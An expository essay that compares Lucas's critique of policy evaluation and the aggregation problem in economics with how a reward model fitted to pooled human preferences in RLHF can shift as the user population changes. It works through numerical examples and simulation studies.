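# The Lucas critique, shifting populations and reward-model overoptimization

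## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Lucas critique is an argument from economics against using patterns in past behaviour to predict the effects of a new government policy. The economist Robert Lucas published it in 1976, when governments were using large statistical models to compare tax and monetary plans. Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they live under, so a new policy can undo the pattern that an economist relies on to evaluate it. AI developers now do something similar when they fit a score to many people's judgements of a language model's answers, then adjust the model until its answers get high scores.

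Suppose that 70% of an assistant's users are programmers and 30% are students. When offered a terse answer and a long one, programmers pick the terse answer 80% of the time and students pick it 10% of the time. A developer who pools everyone's choices sees the terse answer win 59% of comparisons, fits a single score that favours terseness, and trains the assistant to be terse. Many of the students leave. Once programmers make up 90% of users, the terse answer wins 73% of comparisons and a newly fitted score favours terseness much more strongly, although no user's preferences have changed. If the assistant had instead attracted students until they made up 60% of users, the terse answer would have won only 38% of comparisons and the fitted score would have favoured long answers.

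The *composition* of the data is the share of each kind of person or request in it. The first question is whether optimizing a model against a pooled score changes the composition enough to matter. The second is whether the economists' problem is a good guide to the developers' problem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), began with the standard method of his day. Economists described the economy with an equation of the form

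y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t (incomes, investment and so on), x(t) is the set of outside influences, including those the government controls, and ε(t) is a random shock. The economist chooses the form of F in advance and estimates θ, a list of fixed numbers, from past data. To evaluate a government policy, such as a path of future tax rates, the economist then puts it into F and calculates the resulting path of y(t).

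This works only if θ stays put when the path of x changes. But F and θ summarize the decisions of households and firms, those decisions depend on what people expect, and what people expect depends on how the government behaves. Lucas therefore described a government policy as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where the numbers λ define the rule and η(t) is a disturbance. The rest of the economy then follows

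y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

Changing λ changes both the tax rates and θ. An economist who keeps the old θ accounts only for the change in tax rates. Lucas accepted the same models for short-term forecasting, and thought their record there was good and likely to improve. But he argued that forecasting well is no evidence that a model can be used to compare government policies.

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect on the implicit assumption that firms take every tax change to be permanent. Governments, however, wanted the credit as a remedy for recessions, and for that purpose it has to be temporary: a firm that expects to lose the credit next year has a reason to buy its machines now. Lucas imagined a credit that switches on and off at random. Let p be the chance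 that a credit now in force continues next year, and q the chance that an absent one appears. Switching the credit on then raises the stock of equipment that firms want in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the cost of capital and δ the yearly rate of depreciation. If the credit almost never comes but stays for good once it does (q near 0, p near 1), the expression reduces to r + δ, which is 0.29 at Lucas's values of 0.14 and 0.15. If the credit comes often and never lasts (q near 1, p near 0), it is 1.99, about seven times as much. For a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one, Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5. These are order-of-magnitude figures. The calculation has firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to bring the ratio down somewhat. Still, the same firms, with the same machines, respond several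 times more strongly to the same credit when they expect it to be brief.

Some of the numbers in that model don't depend on p and q, such as δ, the rate at which machines wear out whatever the tax authorities do. This suggested addressing the problem by estimating the parameters that describe tastes and technology, often called "deep" or structural parameters, and working out from them how people would behave under each new rule. In his treatment of inflation and output, Lucas similarly expected one parameter, reflecting how readily people shift work and production between periods, to be fairly stable, while another changed with the volatility of demand and so with government policy.

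McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, describe the models that grew out of this idea. These models usually contain a few representative agents, often just one, which are imaginary decision-makers whose choices stand in for those of a whole population. When McDonald and Shalizi generated artificial data from a standard model of this kind and tried to recover its parameters, the estimates were still poor after centuries' worth of data. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show whether the deep parameters would stay fixed if one could measure them. The econometrician John Geweke argued that they might not, because averaging over different people can make a representative agent's "tastes" depend on government policy even if each person's tastes do not.

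### Training a language model from comparisons

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn people's judgements into a training signal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. Other stages use worked examples, or problems whose answers a program can check. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with what people want.

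*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four steps: collecting behaviour, eliciting preferences, inferring a reward and optimizing. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely inherited. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had the model write four to nine responses to each prompt, the request a user types. About 40 contractors ranked the responses, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. In the third step they fitted a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

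The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

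In the example of the programmers and students, the formula gives a terse answer that wins 59% of comparisons a score ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 higher than its rival's. After students leave, the gap is 0.99; if students had become the majority, it would have been −0.49. The gap is 1.39 for programmers alone and −2.20 for students alone, so the pooled reward model's scores match nobody's preference in the example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained on labels pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimizes an implicit rule for adding up preferences, which need not reflect the preferences of society.

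The last step is optimization. The developer adjusts the language model to make the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

as large as possible, where x is a prompt, y a response, π(y|x) the probability that the adjusted model gives that response, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from where it began, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to guard against overoptimization, in which the learned score goes on rising while the quality that it stands for falls.

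Researchers in this field call π a "policy", but the word has two meanings here. A *government policy* is a rule such as a schedule of tax rates. A *model policy* is an AI model's rule for choosing responses, which for a language model means the probabilities π(y|x). The two meanings are related, since Lucas also came to treat a policy as a rule rather than a list of planned actions. But a government policy affects people's circumstances, whereas a model policy produces the responses that people judge.

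In the standard set-up, as Lambert notes, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's response does not influence the next prompt. The mix of requests therefore cannot drift during such a run, but it can drift between runs when a developer gathers fresh prompts from people who have been using the latest model. With InstructGPT, what people asked for already depended, at least in part, on what the model they were using could do. Most of its training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. For the very first version, contractors had to write instructions themselves because customers seldom sent that sort of request to the plain GPT-3 model.

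### Three reasons why a fitted parameter fails

Researchers in both fields tend to quote the same sentence when a fitted pattern breaks. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Central banks had been trying to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had chosen. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, without the kind of deeper analysis that Lucas supplied. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, points out that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data. Goodhart's remark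 does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that go by the name, and comparing Lucas's critique with reward models requires separating three explanations.

People may change their decisions, which is the case Lucas described, and expectations are only one reason they might. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a new fuel tax. Drivers buy less fuel because it costs more, and past data on prices might have predicted that. But they may also see the tax as a bad omen and start saving, become more concerned about the environment, or join a growing boycott, and then the old relation between price and consumption is a misleading guide. The equivalent for a reward model would be a user who comes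 to like long answers after months of reading them, and so would judge the same pair of responses differently.

Alternatively, the population's composition may change while each person's judgments stay the same. The opening question concerns this mechanism, and the programmers and students are an example of it. The mix of requests can change too, as when someone starts asking an assistant for legal advice instead of poems but would still judge any given poem the same way. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from, so swapping some contractors for others did little damage. But all the contractors had passed through the same hiring process, and most were English speakers living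 in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the result is weak evidence about a swap between groups that want different things.

The remaining explanation requires no change in people, and could apply even with a fixed list of prompts and one judge whose preferences never change. A reward model is an approximation, and optimization pushes the language model towards responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Accurate prediction on the old responses does not guarantee accurate prediction on the new ones, a point *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) states formally. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as this kind of shift in responses and shows that standard RLHF may miss the best model policy even with unlimited training data. Developers often retrain the reward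 model on the newest model's responses, which can restore coverage of the responses the model now produces. But if they also draw new prompts and judges from current users, they fit the reward model to a changed mix of prompts and judges.

In principle, one can tell the three explanations apart. If the same people answer differently when shown the same pairs again, their decisions have changed. If refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, reweighted to the new shares of users and requests, reproduces the new scores, the change in composition is enough to explain them. If the scores go wrong on new kinds of response while the people, their judgements and the shares all stay the same, the reward model is generalizing poorly beyond its data.

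The distinction between composition and a wrong model is not sharp, because the composition problem results from a model that leaves out who is judging. A pooled score changes with the shares of programmers and students only because of that omission. A reward model that had this information could learn 1.39 for programmers and −2.20 for students, and neither score would change when the students left. The composition problem can appear even without any new kind of user, request or response.

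## How averaging over different people makes a fitted parameter depend on policy

Geweke (1985), in *Macroeconometric Modeling and the Theory of the Representative Agent*, was doubtful about deep parameters because economists estimate them from national totals. A total such as national employment or consumption combines the decisions of millions of different people by some rule, which is usually implicit. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, quote Geweke's warning that anyone who evaluates a government policy with a model fitted to totals presumes that "the aggregator function is structural with respect to the policy intervention." This means assuming that the policy does not change the adding-up rule. When Geweke wrote, economists had taken great care over how people form expectations and plan ahead, but had mostly ignored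 this requirement.

### How policy gets into the parameter

Write h(x, i) for what a person of kind i does in circumstances x, for example how many hours they work at a given wage. The kind i covers everything about the person that matters to the decision, including savings and skills as well as tastes. Let μ be the distribution of people over kinds. The total, per head, is then

Y(x) = ∫ h(x, i) dμ(i).

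When there are only a few kinds of people, the integral is a weighted average. For the programmers and students, it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

An economist who sees only Y and x fits a representative agent, H(x; θ), by choosing the θ that brings H as close as possible to Y. Since no single person produced the data, H is usually a wrong model, and statisticians call the best-fitting θ of a wrong model its pseudo-true value. It depends on h and also on μ. Suppose that a government policy with settings λ changes μ, perhaps by moving savings from one group to another. Then

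θ = θ(μ(λ)).

In Lucas's equation, θ depended on λ because people changed their decisions. Here the fitted parameter can change even if every h(x, i) stays the same, because the weights in the average change.

This can easily happen, because many government policies are meant to affect some people more than others. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, cites an example by Geweke in which a representative-agent model gives the wrong effects for a production subsidy. He also cites Kupiec and Sharpe, who studied a proposal to calm the stock market with margin requirements, which set the share of a purchase that investors must pay for with their own money. In the economy they constructed, a representative investor can reproduce the market's total behaviour before the reform, but reproducing it afterwards takes a different one, because the new rule constrains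 only some of the people in the market. Predicting the rule's effects from the first investor therefore gives the wrong answer.

Building on Geweke's work, Altissimo, Siviero and Terlizzese (2002) reached a broader conclusion in *How Deep are the Deep Parameters?* They found that when people differ, the behavioural parameters of a representative agent, if such an agent exists at all, depend on government policy. In a 1999 version of the paper, they called this a fairly general feature of models that fit one optimizing agent with rational expectations to macroeconomic data. Their result doesn't establish how far the parameters move, which depends on the case. A small example is enough to show that they may hardly move or may change by a factor of two.

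### An elasticity that belongs to nobody

Suppose that each person either takes a full-time job or stays at home. Each has a reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they would take the job. Reservation wages differ, and they are spread out in such a way that at wage w the employment rate is

F(w) = w^k / (1 + w^k).

The wage w is in units of the median reservation wage, so half the population works when w = 1. A larger k means that reservation wages bunch together more tightly.

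Economists who study taxes want to know the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage by which employment rises when the wage rises by 1%. Differentiating the logarithm of F with respect to the logarithm of w gives

elasticity = k(1 − F).

With k = 1 the elasticity is 0.43 when 57% of people work, 0.40 when 60% do and 0.36 when 64% do.

Nobody in this economy has an elasticity of 0.40. People with reservation wages well below the going wage work full time before and after a pay rise, and people with reservation wages well above it stay at home before and after. Only people with reservation wages just above the going wage respond, by moving from no work to full-time work. The 0.40 depends on how many such people there are compared with how many already have jobs. In a model with one household, the same number would be interpreted as a taste, the household's willingness to work more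 when work pays better. Chang and colleagues make the same observation about the more elaborate economy in which they simulate tax changes.

Government policy can change the elasticity without changing anyone's reservation wage. At a take-home wage of 1.5, employment is 60%. A tax cut that raises the take-home wage to 1.78 raises employment to 64% and lowers the elasticity to 0.36. An economist who assumed a constant elasticity of 0.40 would have predicted 64.2%, too small an error to notice. If take-home pay doubled, the same economist would predict 79%, but actual employment would be 75%. So when the wage changes and the distribution of reservation wages doesn't, treating the elasticity as fixed is a tolerable approximation for modest reforms.

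Policies that change the distribution of reservation wages can shift the elasticity more. A cash grant to everybody makes staying at home more affordable. If it raises every reservation wage by 13%, employment falls from 60% to 57% at an unchanged wage, and the elasticity rises only slightly, to 0.43. But if a redistribution of wealth halves the spread of reservation wages, measured on a logarithmic scale, while leaving employment at 60%, k becomes 2 and the elasticity 0.80. A later pay rise of 10% would then lift employment by 4.5 percentage points instead of 2.3, and nobody could have detected the change beforehand from the employment rate. Tastes for work are the same throughout, since reservation wages have moved only because people's wealth has.

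The same problem arises with technology. Kirman cites a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker about firms that can each use inputs only in fixed proportions, such as a set number of workers per machine. If those proportions follow a Pareto distribution across firms, the firms together behave like a single producer that can smoothly substitute labour for machines. This apparent ease of substitution comes from the variety of firms, since no individual firm can substitute one input for the other.

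### When averaging does no harm

The economist Terence Gorman worked out in 1953 when a sum of different people's demands behaves exactly like the demand of one person. His condition concerns indirect utility, the highest level of satisfaction that someone can reach at prices p with income m. For person i it must have the form

v(p, m; i) = a(p; i) + b(p)m.

The term a can differ from person to person and b can't. Del Canto (2019) describes the Gorman form as both necessary and sufficient for a representative consumer. It implies that person i's demand for any good is α(p; i) + β(p)m, with the same β for everyone. Adding up over the population gives

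total demand = Σ α(p; i) + β(p)M,

where M is total income. Who has the income no longer matters.

Suppose everyone spends 20 cents of each extra dollar on food. Moving $100 from a rich family to a poor one cuts the rich family's food spending by $20 and raises the poor family's by $20, so the fitted relation between national food spending and national income stays the same. But if the poor family spends 40 cents of each extra dollar on food and the rich family spends 10, the same transfer raises food spending by $30 without changing national income, and the fitted relation shifts.

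Gorman's condition thus removes the problem for policies that redistribute income within a fixed population. But the sum of the α terms still depends on who is in the population. If people who dislike a good replace people who strongly like it, total demand for it changes even if everyone has the same β. The condition also fails in the job example, where an extra dollar leads one person to quit and doesn't affect another's decision.

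Kirman thinks few economists would find it believable that everyone responds to an extra dollar in the same way. An alternative is to let people have different tastes, but then each person's spending pattern must not depend on how rich they are, and everyone's share of total income must stay fixed. Most tax reforms would immediately change those shares. Del Canto gives a rough idea of how far a representative-agent model can be from the data. The model predicts that people spend about 4 cents of an extra dollar within a year, whereas many empirical estimates lie between 20 and 50 cents.

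Gorman's condition may not hold even approximately when people are nearly alike. Kirman and Koch showed that even if all consumers have identical preferences and almost identical incomes, their total demand can have practically any shape, including shapes that no single rational consumer could produce. The condition requires people to respond alike to extra income, and people with the same tastes may not do so if richer people spend an extra dollar differently from poorer ones.

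Results by Hildenbrand and Grandmont, which Kirman also reviews, show that a wide enough spread of incomes or preferences can make total demand smooth and well behaved. In Grandmont's version, individuals have to stay within their budgets but don't have to choose what is best for them. This helps with fitting a demand curve, but it gives no reason to interpret the curve as any individual's preferences, and a policy that narrows the spread could make demand less well behaved.

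Maliar and Maliar (2005) derive a utility function for society as a whole in some cases where Gorman's representative consumer does not exist. This function contains extra parameters that describe how people differ. Including these parameters lets a researcher account for changes in them when policy changes the population. Otherwise, the researcher will mistake them for part of society's tastes.

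### A household with impossible tastes

*Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) tests what happens when an economist ignores all this and fits one household anyway. It uses simulated data, so everyone's true preferences are known. The simulated economy has many workers with identical tastes but different, changing productivity. Workers can save and can borrow up to a limit, but they cannot insure against bad spells. Each works either a fixed number of hours or not at all, and on average 60% work. Prices adjust freely and every market clears.

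The fitted household gets satisfaction from consumption C and dislikes hours of work H, according to the formula

C^(1−σ)/(1 − σ) − ψH^(1+γ)/(1 + γ).

The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra hour of work becomes more unpleasant as hours increase, and 1/γ is the household's elasticity of labour supply. All the simulated workers have γ = 2.5, which gives an elasticity of 0.4. If γ is negative, an extra hour becomes less unpleasant as the household works more. Its utility function then has the wrong curvature (it is non-concave), and the household would often work longer when wages are low.

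An and colleagues first checked their method on data from an economy that actually contained just one household. They then applied it to their main economy and to two simpler ones, one with only limited borrowing and insurance and the other with only all-or-nothing work. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates of γ across samples of 640 quarters each. In each case, the conditions for sensible choices of work and consumption were estimated together.

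| Simulated economy | Estimated γ (true value for individuals: 2.5) |
|---|---|
| One household | 2.65 (0.14) |
| Different workers, limited borrowing and insurance, all-or-nothing work | −0.01 (0.05) |
| Different workers, limited borrowing and insurance, flexible hours | 2.63 (0.15) |
| Different workers, full insurance, all-or-nothing work | 0.79 (0.07) |

In the main economy, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. When An and colleagues used only the condition that governs the timing of work, it was clearly negative, at −0.24. United States data for 1964 to 2003 gave similarly odd estimates of γ, from −0.57 to 0.18 depending on the condition and the choice of statistical instruments. Earlier economists had taken such estimates as a sign that labour markets fail to clear. The simulation shows that an economy where markets always clear can produce the same nonsensical estimates,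 though it doesn't prove those economists wrong about the United States.

In the first of the two simpler economies, people could choose their hours freely, and differences between workers did little damage to the estimate. Their consumption tended to rise and fall together, so the error from averaging barely varied over time and the estimate was close to the truth. In the second, with full insurance and all-or-nothing work, the estimate was stable but implied an elasticity of about 1.3, three times that of any individual. It described the objective of an imaginary planner who sends the most productive people to work. The representative household became incoherent only when all-or-nothing work was combined with limited insurance. A representative household can therefore fit well even when people differ, but a good fit doesn't show that its parameters describe anyone's preferences.

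In these simulations, An and colleagues tested whether a representative household can describe one economy under one fixed government policy. This is a weaker test than Geweke's, because a representative household could pass it even if its fitted parameters would change when taxes do.

### Predicting people's choices without sharing their preferences

Economists also use a fitted household to judge whether a reform makes people better off. They compute the household's utility before and after the reform and recommend the reform if utility goes up. Kirman argues that this method can fail even when the household's choices match the population's total choices both before and after the reform.

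His evidence is an example that Michael Jerison published in 1984. Two people have fixed shares of total income and somewhat different tastes, and their combined purchases equal those of a single representative consumer. Jerison found two situations, each with its own prices and total income, where the representative prefers the first but both people prefer the second. The representative's preference therefore can't be a compromise between theirs.

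This can happen because market totals are measured in dollars. Suppose prices and income move from one situation to the other in small steps, chosen so that the representative is indifferent to each. At every step, one person's gain in dollars equals the other's loss. But a dollar is worth more to a person when the goods they like are cheap. If each person gains dollars when those goods are cheap and loses dollars when they are expensive, both end up better off, even though the totals show no gain.

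Jerison's example shows that such a disagreement is possible, but Kirman does not estimate how often it occurs. The example also shows that a fitted utility function may predict total behaviour perfectly under both the old policy and the new one and still be the wrong standard for choosing between them.

### Who picks which health plan

The examples so far come from theory and simulation. In *Selection on moral hazard in health insurance*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied a real population, workers at the aluminium company Alcoa, to find out how much less people spend on medical care when they pay more of the cost themselves, and whether that reduction depends on who chooses which insurance plan.

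In 2004 Alcoa began replacing its old health insurance plans with a new set, some of which had high deductibles, the amount patients pay before the insurance starts to contribute. The company could change unionized workers' benefits only when their union's contract expired, so different groups switched in different years for reasons unrelated to their health. The main data cover 4,477 employees in 28 unions over 2003 and 2004, or 7,570 employee-years. Einav and colleagues compared employees who had switched with those who had not, over a longer period that ran to 2006, and found that the new set of plans reduced yearly spending by about $590 per employee. The implied elasticity of spending with respect to patients' share of the cost was −0.14, not far from the −0.2 that economists often take from the RAND experiment, which assigned insurance plans at random.

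That figure is an average over everyone who switched. To find out how people differ, Einav and colleagues fitted a model in which employees vary in their expected medical need, their caution about risk, and how much extra care they use when insurance pays for it, a response economists call moral hazard. Employees in the model anticipate this response when they choose a plan, so someone who will see the doctor much more often under generous insurance has more reason to buy it.

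In the model, responses to the deductible varied widely between employees. Moving from the plan with no deductible to the one with the highest deductible ($3,000 for a family, $1,500 for a single person) would cut an employee's yearly spending by $348 on average. The median cut would be only $48, and a tenth of employees would cut their spending by more than $1,000. Employees with large responses tended to avoid the high deductible. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of responsiveness lowered the share choosing that plan by about 23 percentage points, almost the same as the effect of an equivalent move in expected medical need.

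Einav and colleagues then let the price difference between the two plans vary. At a difference where only 10% of employees chose the high deductible, those employees cut their spending by just over $130 each. If everyone had moved to the high deductible, the average cut would have been about $350. An employer who took the $350 from a randomized trial and applied it to the 10% who volunteer would overstate the savings by a factor of more than two and a half. The trial would still be sound, because random assignment makes the people in each plan alike, so it can measure the effect of the deductible. For the same reason, it can't show what happens when people choose their own plans.

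The price of the generous plan changes μ, the mix of people who hold the high-deductible plan, and so changes the average response in that plan. Each employee's own response stays fixed, partly because the model assumes that responsiveness is a permanent trait. The model also assumes that employees correctly foresee their medical risks. The gap between $130 and $350 is therefore an estimate that depends on these assumptions, and it comes from one company with a workforce that was 84% male. Some more direct evidence points in the same direction, though the estimates are imprecise. Workers who had chosen generous insurance under the old system cut their spending more than twice as much after the switch as those who had chosen less generous insurance, even though their share of the costs rose by less.

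The mix of people in each plan may not always respond quickly to price. Alcoa raised the relative price of generous coverage substantially in 2005 and again in 2006, years that Einav and colleagues left out of their main model, yet very few employees who already had the new plans changed their choice. The $130 applies to people choosing afresh from a new menu. Among people who already have a plan, the same price change could leave the mix, and so the average response, almost unchanged.

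## A simulated economy whose fitted preferences change with taxes

A fitted parameter may change with government policy without making the advice based on it much worse. Measuring the error requires comparing a reform's true effect with the effect predicted by a representative-household model, but nobody can observe the same country under two tax systems at once. Chang and colleagues therefore simulated an economy under six combinations of taxes and transfers. They fitted a representative-household model to the economy's totals each time and compared the model's predictions with the simulated outcomes.

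The numbers below come from the tables of Chang, Kim and Schorfheide's 2010 discussion paper, whose text gives slightly different values in a few places. Their 2011 revision, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, reaches the same conclusions. A journal version followed in 2013, and individual figures may have changed a little between versions.

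### Identical tastes and unequal luck

The simulated economy closely resembles the main one that An and colleagues studied, with all-or-nothing work, limited borrowing and no insurance. In each quarter, a household gets satisfaction

ln c − B·h^(1+1/γ)/(1 + 1/γ)

from consuming c and working h hours, where B sets how unpleasant work is. The parameter γ is the elasticity of labour supply (An and colleagues used the same letter for its inverse), and it equals 0.4 for every household. A job takes up a third of a household's available time. Each household pays one tax on earnings and another on the return on its savings, receives the same cash transfer as everyone else, and can borrow up to about half of an average worker's yearly earnings.

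Households are identical except for random changes in their productivity, and therefore their wages, from quarter to quarter. Chang and colleagues estimated the size of these changes from a long-running survey of American families. Households save in good times, and some grow rich while others end up at the borrowing limit. The richest fifth own 62% of all wealth in the model, compared with 76% in the United States according to the 1984 survey.

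The only disturbance that affects everyone at once is a random change in technology. Chang and colleagues left out changes in tastes so that they would know any that appeared in the fitted model were errors. Their benchmark is the United States in 1984, with a 29% tax on labour income, a 35% tax on capital income, and 36% of government spending going to transfers. Under that policy, 60% of simulated households work.

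The representative household that they fitted to this economy has a similar objective,

Z(t) × [ln C(t) − (H(t)/B(t))^(1+1/ν)/(1 + 1/ν)].

C and H are now total consumption and total employment, and ν is the economy-wide elasticity of labour supply. Z and B vary at random. When B is high the household is more willing to work, and when Z is high it cares more about the present quarter. Macroeconomists routinely include such "preference shocks" in their models. Chang and colleagues otherwise made the test easier for the fitted model by giving it the true tax rates, depreciation rate and share of output that goes to labour.

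When taxes change, the fitted household chooses a new best plan, so the model accounts for the change in decisions that Lucas emphasized. It cannot account for changes in who works or how much each person owns. Any shift in its parameters therefore comes from the aggregation problem that Geweke raised.

### A good fit to the wrong economy

Chang and colleagues first fitted the model to 50 years of quarterly data on output, consumption and employment, and estimated ν at 1.72. With 625 years of data the estimate was 2.14, which should be close to the pseudo-true value. Both are several times 0.4, the value for every household. The 90% intervals, 1.57 to 1.86 and 2.01 to 2.26, do not overlap, so the shorter sample gives a false impression of precision even before any tax changes.

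An economist with 50 years of data from the simulated economy would still have had little reason to doubt the representative-household model. It was wrong, but it fitted unusually well by the standards of the field. Chang and colleagues compared it with a vector autoregression, a flexible statistical model that predicts each series from recent values of all of them and assumes almost nothing about how an economy works. The simulated data favoured the representative-household model by odds of about ten billion to one. When the researchers repeated the comparison on real American data, the odds favoured the autoregression even more heavily.

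The model fitted well partly because the preference shocks absorbed the error. They accounted for 38% of the variation in employment in the 50-year sample and 47% in the longer one, although nobody's tastes ever changed. As technology improves and worsens, different households move in and out of work, which disturbs the relation between total employment, wages and consumption. The fitted model has only one household, so it can explain the disturbance only as a change in that household's tastes.

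One warning sign was that the estimated preference shocks had correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 with technology, although the model assumes the two are unrelated. Economists disagree about whether preference shocks in real data are genuine changes in demand or a symptom of a wrong model. The question is important for the United States, where the same fitted model attributes almost all the variation in employment to preference shocks. Chang and colleagues' simulation shows that a wrong model can produce large preference shocks on its own, but not how much of the American variation arises this way.

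### Six policies and six elasticities

Chang and colleagues then changed the taxes and transfers, reran the economy with the same random shocks, and refitted the representative household to 625 years of new data. The taxes and transfers they tried stay within the range of American policy since the mid-twentieth century.

| Government policy | Labour tax | Capital tax | Transfers as share of government spending | Employment rate | Fitted elasticity (0.4 for every household) |
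|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (1984) | 29% | 35% | 36% | 60% | 2.14 |
| Labour tax cut | 22% | 35% | 36% | 64% | 1.44 |
| Capital tax rise | 29% | 47% | 36% | 60% | 2.23 |
| More transfers | 29% | 35% | 50% | 57% | 3.58 |
| 1960 policy | 22.9% | 44.3% | 22.4% | 66% | 1.22 |
| 2004 policy | 26.9% | 32.7% | 41.7% | 60% | 2.10 |

The highest elasticity is almost three times the lowest. The 90% intervals are narrow (the widest, for more transfers, runs from 3.28 to 3.87), so estimation error can't explain the differences.

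Reservation wages are part of the explanation, and they work much as they did in the earlier example of full-time jobs. The labour tax cut draws more households into work and leaves fewer on the verge of taking a job, and larger transfers have the opposite effect.

Chang and colleagues also calculated an elasticity directly from the spread of reservation wages in each economy. It was 1.21 at the benchmark, 1.13 after the labour tax cut, 0.90 under the 1960 policy and 1.23 with more transfers. Under these three policy changes, the direct measure moves in the same direction as the fitted elasticity, but much less. More transfers, for example, raise the direct measure by only 2% and the fitted one by 67%. With the capital tax rise and the 2004 policy, the two measures move in opposite directions, though the fitted elasticity hardly changes. The direct calculation holds everyone's wealth and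 earnings fixed, whereas in the simulation they shift whenever technology does. So the shape of the reservation-wage distribution cannot by itself explain how far the fitted elasticity moved.

Policy also changes who works. Productive households earn more from a job, so they tend to be working already, and the households that join when employment rises tend to be less productive. After the labour tax cut, employment rises by about 6% but output per worker falls by 3%. With more transfers, the least productive workers leave and output per worker rises by about 3%. The fitted model counts workers but doesn't measure their productivity, so it attributes these changes to technology. In the model, technology appears about 2% worse after the tax cut and about 4% worse under the 1960 policy, although firms use the same technology throughout.

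Counting workers also makes labour supply look more elastic. The households that move in and out of work with the business cycle produce less than the average worker, so the number of workers varies more than the amount of effective labour. Chang and colleagues cite evidence of the same pattern in the real economy. The economist Mark Bils estimated from American survey data that newly hired workers earn 19% less, on average, than existing ones.

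The fitted household is also too patient. Every simulated household discounts the future at about 6.8% a year, but the fitted rate is 2.8%. The simulated households save partly because they fear a run of low wages. The representative household faces no such risk, so the model can match their saving only if that household is more patient than any of them. The labour tax cut strengthens the motive to save, because transfers are a fixed share of tax revenue and fall with it. The fitted discount rate then drops to 2.6%. An economist comparing the two fits would conclude that lower taxes had made people more patient.

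### Choosing a policy with the fitted household

Suppose the benchmark government fits the representative household to 50 years of data and uses it to choose one of the five alternatives. In this small optimization problem, the score is the fitted household's welfare, which is a proxy for the average welfare of the simulated households.

Chang and colleagues measured both as a percentage of consumption. A gain of 5% means that the new policy is worth as much, on average, as 5% more consumption in every quarter under the old one. The predictions are based on economists' usual assumption that the fitted tastes and technology will stay the same after the reform.

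| Government policy | Predicted change in welfare (90% interval) | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tax cut | 6.60% to 6.68% | 4.51% |
| 2004 policy | 3.75% to 3.79% | 4.07% |
| More transfers | 3.10% to 3.18% | 5.80% |
| 1960 policy | 0.16% to 0.44% | −3.09% |
| Capital tax rise | −3.52% to −3.25% | −2.61% |

The government would choose the labour tax cut, expecting a gain of about 6.6%, and would get 4.5%. The best option, more transfers, would have brought 5.8%, but the fitted model ranks it only third. The government would still get more than three-quarters of that gain. Fitting the model to the longer sample doesn't change the ranking.

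The outcome depends on which options are available. If the 1960 policy had been the only alternative to the benchmark, the government would have adopted it for a predicted gain of about 0.3% and suffered a loss of 3.1%. The table contains this one case in which following the score makes people worse off, although the 1960 policy does not have the highest score.

The wrong choice and the overestimate are connected, because a government that picks the policy with the highest predicted value is more likely to pick one whose value the model exaggerates. The fitted model overestimates the value of two of the five policies and underestimates the other three. With only five options, though, the government optimizes the score only weakly. Chang and colleagues didn't run the harder test of searching all possible tax rates for the combination the fitted household would prefer most.

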